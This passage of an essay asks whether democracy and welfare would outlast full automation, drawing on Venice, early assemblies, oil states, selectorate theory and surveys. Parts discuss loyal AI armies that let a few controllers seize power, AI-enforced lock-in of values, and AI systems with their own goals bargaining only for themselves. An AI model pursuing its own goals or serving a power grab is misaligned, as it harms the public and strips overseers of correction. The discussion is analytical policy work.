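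Pensioners have powerful allies in workers, though, who expect to draw pensions themselves and many of whom have parents they would otherwise have to support. Pensioners can also argue that they earned their benefits through decades of work and taxes. After full automation, younger people might never have paid such taxes, and there would be no large group of workers to defend everyone else. On the other hand, there would be no working majority to resent supporting people without jobs.

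Pensioners and Gulf citizens can both receive generous benefits without working, but pensioners in a democracy can vote out a government that cuts those benefits. The treatment of these pensioners is good evidence that elected governments will look after people whose labor they don't need, but much weaker evidence that a country would keep holding meaningful elections if its rulers needed nobody's labor.

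### How Venice closed its council

Medieval Venice is a clear case of an elite taking political opportunities away. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, describe how long-distance trade first opened up the city's politics by enriching a broad group of merchants. These merchants ended the nearly hereditary rule of the doge, the head of state, in 1032 and established a parliament in 1172. A new contract, the colleganza, let even fairly poor merchants join trading voyages and share the profits.

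Newly rich families kept entering the parliament, known as the Great Council, and displacing older ones. Puga and Trefler tracked this using 8,178 names from its membership lists. Of 162 families with seats in the early and mid-1260s, 47 had none by the mid-1290s. At that rate, half the original families would have lost their seats within about 57 years.

The most powerful families responded by trying to control who could join Venice's Great Council. Four proposals failed between 1286 and 1296, but one passed in February 1297. It let recent members return if 12 of the 40 members of a smaller council approved, and made entry much harder for everyone else. By 1323, a man could join only if his father and grandfather had been members. By the early 1330s, the nobles had also shut other Venetians out of the most profitable trade.

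Puga and Trefler explain the timing with a model in which the richest merchants can exclude others only if they are strong enough to defeat a revolt, so they win over some of the newly rich families that might lead one. The real council admitted many such families and grew from an average of 415 members to about 950. It also prepared to use force. After an armed uprising nearly succeeded in June 1310, it created the Council of Ten to track down the rebels, which soon had its own police. Historians disagree about whether the rebels opposed the closure or had personal and family motives.

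Venice is a poor test of the labor incentive because the excluded merchants were still useful and the council had never represented ordinary workers. The leading families shut out competitors because they had grown strong enough to do it. Venice is better evidence of how quickly an elite can act when it no longer fears the people it excludes. The council had existed for 125 years, and it became hereditary over the next 26. Families then left it at about a ninth of the earlier rate, and the hereditary nobility ruled until the republic fell in 1797.

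### Assemblies that rulers could do without

In other places, assemblies faded because rulers found a way to raise money without them. The political scientist David Stasavage studies "early democracy," in which rulers of weak states governed with councils or assemblies. In the Democracy Paradox interview *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), he said it seems to have emerged independently in many different societies. A Cato Institute review of his book reports that more than half of 186 sampled societies had local governing councils.

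Stasavage argues that rulers without officials did not know what people produced or how much tax they could pay. They had to ask, and people could demand a say in return for information and money. Subjects who could move out of the ruler's reach had even more leverage. A ruler with a bureaucracy could measure harvests and collect taxes without anyone's consent. China's emperors built one early, while medieval European rulers, who raised barely 1% of national income in taxes, had to keep bargaining.

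An assembly can lapse without anyone abolishing it. French kings stopped calling the Estates-General after 1614 and relied on taxes that their own officials could collect. The assembly still existed in law, but it protected nobody for the next 175 years. The king called it again only in 1789, when the crown was close to bankruptcy and needed consent for new taxes.

AI could give governments a much better bureaucracy than any emperor had. An economy that ran on a few large data centers would also be easier to measure and tax than millions of farms. But some assemblies survived the growth of bureaucracy. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, Stasavage argues that if government by consent comes first, a country can later build a bureaucracy "without veering inevitably into autocracy or despotism." Today's democracies have both, which is encouraging. But the countries that kept their assemblies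 still needed people to work, fight and pay taxes after they had built bureaucracies, so they do not show whether government by consent can survive when the government needs none of these things from its people.

### Rulers change faster than attitudes

The table compares how long political rights lasted, or how soon they changed, after rulers lost a reason to cooperate with other people or to fear them.

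| Case | What rulers no longer needed or feared | Effect on political rights | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil-producing autocracies | Much of their tax revenue from citizens | Fewer became democratic | Within about 10 years of nationalization |
| Venice | Defeat by the people they excluded | The council became hereditary | 26 years |
| France | Consent to many taxes | The assembly stopped meeting | 175 years without a meeting |
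| United States | Conscripts | No loss of suffrage | More than 50 years so far |
| Norway | Some tax revenue from citizens | No loss of democracy | More than 50 years so far |

In these cases, either rulers restricted participation over years or a few decades, or rights survived with no sign of gradual decline. Neither outcome resembles the steady decay that a half-life describes. Oil's estimated effect was nearly five times as large over five years as over one, so governments took some time to respond, but much less than a generation.

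Attitudes among immigrants' descendants changed more slowly, with half-lives of about 22 to 91 years. If Venetians' belief in an open council had a half-life of 50 years, about 70% of it would have remained when the council became fully hereditary. That would fit the resistance to the new nobility, including another conspiracy in 1328, although the rebels' motives are uncertain. By then the Council of Ten could find and execute the plotters, so even if the old belief survived, it did not restore the rights Venetians had lost.

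The United States and Norway are more hopeful examples, but their governments still depended on citizens' work and taxes throughout those fifty years. Rights survived there long enough to be encouraging about the loss of a single incentive, but they are not evidence of how long rights would last if all the incentives disappeared.

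## What carries over to a world of full automation

No government has yet stopped needing its citizens altogether, so forecasts about full automation have to go beyond the evidence. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, sorts these forecasts by their assumptions about what sustains rights and welfare. The "thin veneer" view is that only the leverage of ordinary people sustains them. The "deep utopia" view is that they are sustained by a generosity that grows with wealth. Leicht's own "thick veneer" view is that institutions and values would last for a while without leverage and then decay.

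### Rights as a thin veneer

On the thin-veneer view, powerful people put up with democracy and welfare because everyone else could otherwise stop working or rebel. Some people reply that a population without jobs would still matter as consumers. But Leicht points out that a small group of owners could do the consuming, and that a government that gives people money to spend could spend it itself.

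The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a future in which elites no longer depend on workers. They would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a universal basic income. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome.

Norms described in earlier sections often outlasted their economic causes. Indian ports stayed peaceful after silt had closed them to ships, and Britain spent heavily for decades to suppress a profitable slave trade. The thin-veneer view, that rights and tolerance vanish when people lose their leverage, is therefore wrong about people in general. It fits rulers better. In Venice, the leading families closed their council to new families within a generation of becoming strong enough to defeat a revolt.

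### Generosity that grows with wealth

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, defends the opposite view in *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). It expects wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence level, while living standards rise sharply. It points out that rich countries spent less than 10% of national income on pensions, health care and other social programs in the early twentieth century, and now spend 15% to 35%. It also compares humanity's future to the position of Qatar's citizens, who make up about 6% of the country's workforce and receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month.

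The best example offered against the thin-veneer view is child labor. As machines took over farm and factory work, families needed their children's wages less, and governments banned child labor and built schools. Children's treatment improved as their work lost value, which is hard to explain on that view. But children had parents to defend them and would grow up to do valuable work, while adults after full automation would have no similar protectors and no prospect of doing valuable work.

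Leicht concedes that social spending kept rising even as armies became smaller and more technical, which should have reduced ordinary people's power. But over the same century most adults gained the vote and their work became more productive, so the trend doesn't show whether governments spent more out of generosity or because ordinary people had leverage. Barnett and colleagues argue that rich people must have little political power, or they would have abolished progressive taxes long ago, but this evidence comes from countries where everyone else still works. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's demand for computing power has already concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in capturing their regulators.

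Barnett and colleagues calculate that if the US economy and its tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. However, Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment made up just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024. If those taxes disappeared and all others grew tenfold, revenue would be about 3.3 times its present level. New taxes on profits could make up the difference, and even without them the government could probably afford to be generous, but it might not choose to be.

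The United States cut USAID, its foreign aid agency, even though aid was a small expense for such a rich country. This example, from Leicht, suggests that rich countries won't necessarily be generous even when they can easily afford it. The people who lost this aid could not vote in American elections, so the example is better evidence about how a country treats people outside its electorate than about how it treats its citizens. The comparison with Qatar is also reassuring only if people without jobs keep a standing like that of Qatar's citizens rather than its migrants, and wealth alone would not ensure that.

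### Decay that nobody could repair

On the thick-veneer view, habit and surviving values would sustain institutions during the first years. Leicht expects them to weaken later because people support welfare partly out of a sense of shared risk. Most people now work, could lose their jobs and can imagine needing help. After full automation, a few owners would know they would never need it, and might come to see everyone else as freeloaders. Welfare would shrink gradually, and the people who lost it would have no way to get it back.

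A fall in the chance of recovering democracy after a breakdown could matter more than any increase in the risk of breakdown. Suppose that 1.5% of democracies break down each year, roughly the recent rate, and that a country that has lost its democracy has a 10% chance each year of regaining it. Of the countries that start as democracies, about 87% will be democracies a century later. If the chance of recovery falls to 1% a year, the figure is 45%, and if recovery is impossible, it is 22%.

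Under full automation, workers could no longer use strikes to help repair liberal norms. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting, and American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment. Both groups succeeded because employers still needed their labor.

Revolt would also become harder. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch 16 million people, or one for roughly every 60 inhabitants, according to Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*. A regime could use AI to watch every citizen at a fraction of the cost, without depending on 280,000 people who might stop cooperating. Page describes a study in China which found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition technology.

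Citizens could use AI to watch politicians too. In Brazil, activists built a program called Rosie that flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. But exposing a corrupt politician helps only if voters, courts or colleagues can still punish the offense.

Leicht does not say how long the first, stable period would last, so his view would fit a decline that began after five years or after a hundred. He expects the decline to be slow, which is plausible for welfare budgets and public attitudes. But some governments in the previous section restricted rights within years or decades, while the rest left them alone. A long period without visible decay might therefore end abruptly.

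### Competition between states

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, also accepts that institutions have a lot of inertia but expects incentives to win in the long run, partly because a country cannot choose its institutions freely if rivals might conquer or outgrow it. This argument comes from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and coauthors. In that model, each technology makes certain kinds of society possible, and only the more competitive kinds survive. A new technology can leave people worse off even if it makes better societies possible, because it may also make harsher ones more competitive.

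Suppose a liberal state has a strength of 6 and a repressive one has 5, and that a state falls if a rival is more than 2 points stronger. Both survive. Automation then raises the liberal state to 7 and the repressive one to 10. The liberal state is stronger than before, but it now trails by 3 points, so it has to copy its rival or fall.

Fast growth would make small disadvantages matter sooner. Some forecasters expect an automated economy to grow by 20% to 30% a year. If a repressive state grew by 30% a year, and a liberal one by 27% because it spent more on its people, the repressive economy would double relative to the liberal one in about 30 years. With growth rates of 3% and 2.7%, this would take nearly 240 years.

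These calculations assume that liberal norms would make a state weaker. Supporting a large population would use resources, but elections and free speech might weaken a state very little if machines ran its economy. They might weaken it more if, as Duvenaud fears, people without jobs used their freedom to paralyze the state.

Competition might also become less dangerous. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, MacAskill considers a future in which territory is much easier to defend than to conquer. A liberal state could then survive next to a stronger rival. A single world power would end the competition, but Drago and Laine object that nobody could correct such a power if it became corrupt. They hope that AI will eventually help countries cooperate, but expect it to replace workers first.

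Of the forces in these forecasts, sincere belief in rights could do the least to resist competition, because a ruler who holds that belief could still lose to one who doesn't. But the historical evidence for the effect of competition comes from changes like the shift from bronze to iron weapons, which do not show how quickly competition would affect modern democracies.

### Whether votes are enough

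Goldstein and Salib expect democracy to keep working because people would still have votes. They rely partly on selectorate theory, in which a leader stays in power by satisfying a large enough group of supporters, called the winning coalition. Suppose a leader of 1,000 people has 100 units to spend. If 10 supporters are enough, each can receive 10 units. If the leader needs 501, each can receive only about 0.2, so the leader does better by spending the 100 units on something like clean water that is worth 0.5 to each person. A leader who needs many supporters therefore provides public goods, whether or not those supporters have jobs.

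Goldstein and Salib add that full automation would make demand for redistribution widespread, since nearly everyone would have lost their work. Voters could protect themselves without understanding economic policy, because they would only have to notice that life was getting worse and vote the government out. Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Marx, who expected industrial wealth to concentrate until capitalism reached a crisis, and did not foresee the welfare state. But full automation would make workers useless to employers, while industry in Marx's time was making them more useful.

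The theory also takes the size of the winning coalition as given. A president who loses an election has to leave because soldiers and officials would not obey a loser. If machines replaced the soldiers and officials and obeyed the president, the real winning coalition might be the few people who controlled the machines, even if millions still voted. Goldstein and Salib recognized this problem in an interview with Forethought, where they discussed how loyal AI officials and armies could make autocracy more competitive by removing the need for human supporters.

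Their paper suggests that AI systems with their own goals might also put pressure on leaders, and might want redistribution if they were poor. Leaders would then have reason to fear these systems, but the systems might bargain only for themselves.

Goldstein and Salib's case is strongest for the early years of full automation in an established democracy, when elections would still decide who governs and most voters would want a share of the new wealth. The case is weaker for later years, because voting alone does not make a losing government leave.

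### What fear of losing work does to trust

Voters can protect themselves only if they take part in politics, and the belief that AI will replace their work may discourage them. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) analyzed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers controlled for other political views and social background. The survey dates from 2021, and the average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, slightly more pessimistic than the midpoint, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*.

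To test whether the belief causes the distrust, Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. They preregistered the experiments, committing to their analysis in advance. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces human labor, and others read about one in which it creates jobs. The first group reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with AI's development.

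The experiments compared two opposite stories, so part of the difference in trust may come from the hopeful story raising it. They also measured reactions to a short text, and those reactions may fade. And people can lose trust in how democracy works because they care about democracy, so lower trust does not mean they have stopped believing in elections or equal rights.

The pessimistic belief is now common. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. If the experimental result holds outside the laboratory, trust in democracy could start to fall while employers still need workers, so public support could already be weaker when the labor incentive ends.

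Other surveys suggest that pessimists still want the government to act. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents expected a range of harmful economic effects, and this group favored taxing and regulating AI. Another 33.5% expected AI to complement workers' skills and bring at least some benefits, and the rest were skeptical or unsure. But AI has not yet divided voters sharply, and Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why.

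An automated state could provide good services and still lose public trust. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which trust in government rose modestly when people read about the benefits of using AI for routine tasks. When they read about the problems of delegating decisions to AI, they trusted institutions less and felt a greater loss of control.

### A faster clock

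The half-lives in earlier sections come from societies where politics moved at human speed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) points out that AI could speed up both technological progress and political conflict, so that people would live through far more upheaval in a single year.

If full automation made crises more frequent, a norm that rulers reconsider in each crisis would fade faster, but beliefs that fade between generations would not. Suppose the norm loses 2% of its strength in every crisis. Its half-life would be about 34 years with one crisis a year and about 3.4 years with ten.

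If medicine greatly extended human lives, attitudes would change even more slowly than they do now. This would preserve liberal beliefs among people who already hold them, but it would also preserve the beliefs of an autocrat and his supporters.

### The few who control AI

Surveys of attitudes report averages, but after full automation the views of a handful of people might matter more than the average view. Suppose 90% of a population believes in equal rights, and ten people chosen at random control the country's AI systems. The chance that all ten believe in equal rights is 35%. If any one of them could seize power alone, there would be about a 65% chance that rights were in danger. If seizing power required all ten to agree, the group would almost certainly include at least one believer who could refuse.

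How a country divides control over its AI could therefore matter more than whether public support for rights is 80% or 90%. Assuming a random draw is also too optimistic, because people who seek power are not typical. MacAskill thinks would-be world dictators are especially likely to be narcissists or psychopaths.

These few people might work for a government or a private company. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe free societies as being in a narrow corridor between a state that dominates everyone and a state too weak to govern, and argue that AI could push a society out on either side. If companies with powerful AI became stronger than the state, courts might still rule in favor of citizens but be unable to enforce their decisions. The government would also be too weak to seize a dominant company's wealth, as Goldstein and Salib expect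 voters to demand if ownership becomes too concentrated.

### Machines that teach values

In Bisin and Verdier's model, children who do not learn a norm at home copy a random adult. If they learned from AI systems instead, the companies or governments that trained those systems would influence what millions of children believe. Let *h* be the share of children who take their parents' view, *q* the share of adults who hold the norm, and *v* the share of the remaining children to whom AI systems teach it. In the next generation, the share who hold the norm is

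*hq* + (1 − *h*)*v*.

Suppose half of children take their beliefs from the previous generation (*h* = 0.5) and 90% of adults believe in equal rights. If AI systems teach this belief to all the other children, the share of people who hold it rises to 95% in one generation. If they teach it to only half of the other children, the share falls to 70% in one generation and 60% in the next, and keeps moving toward 50%. In the long run, the share approaches *v*, the fraction of the other children who are taught the belief, regardless of where it started.

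The evidence that AI can teach people facts about politics is stronger than the evidence that it can change their values. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which using AI to research political questions improved people's ability to tell true information from false about as much as an ordinary internet search did.

MacAskill expects a larger change, because most new minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose the systems' preferences. Parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator might then need no secret police, because the population would sincerely approve of the regime. A free society could make its own mistakes permanent by designing its successors to agree with it, since moral views have often improved when young people rejected what their elders believed.

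The design of automated military and police systems could also protect liberal norms. Human soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and in South Korea in 2024 many were reluctant to use force. Engineers could design automated systems to refuse unlawful orders every time, even from the head of government.

### Rules that machines enforce

Forethought's essay explains how AI could make a constitution last. A country would train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to uphold it, then build its military and police systems to obey that AI in any dispute. The country would store copies of the AI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, the country could restart an original copy to check that they still followed the same rules. MacAskill compares restarting a copy to raising the ghosts of the American founders to ask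 what they meant.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI institutions could preserve almost any set of values for at least millions of years. Regimes have usually fallen because of foreign enemies, the death of leaders, new technologies that favored other values, or rebellion. A dominant institution run by AI might prevent all four. Preventing only one would probably not be enough. For example, they cite an estimate that the average dictator would rule just four years longer if people did not age. They are less certain that an AI's values would never drift, and they acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to reliably give advanced AI the goals they intend.

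Finnveden and colleagues argue that such institutions are possible, not that they are likely. They assume that one institution has unchallenged military and economic power, or that most of the world's powers agree to create one. Goldstein and Salib reply that nothing in history has had such dominance, and that groups in a democracy would have little reason to accept a permanent settlement when elections, contracts and laws already let them make more flexible ones.

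But a government might not need permanent control from the start. MacAskill suggests that leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. If the risk of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the chance of keeping power forever is about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10% in every period, the leaders would almost certainly lose power eventually.

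AI-enforced institutions could also entrench liberal norms. MacAskill thinks the American founders' values might last extremely long if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds such institutions on them. The norms would then only have to survive until those institutions existed. If their strength halved every 50 years, 81% of it would remain after 15 years. Finnveden and colleagues suggest protecting a few sources of change, such as voting and moral debate, so that later generations could still correct earlier mistakes.

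Powerful people would have to agree to rules that constrain them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals who do not trust one another might agree to such rules, because a jointly built AI could enforce their compromise. Such an AI could also enforce a promise between rulers and citizens, such as a guarantee that police machines would defend an election result against the president. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites make lasting promises only when citizens can threaten them. Citizens would therefore have their best chance of winning such a guarantee before full automation, while they can still strike and the government still depends on human soldiers.
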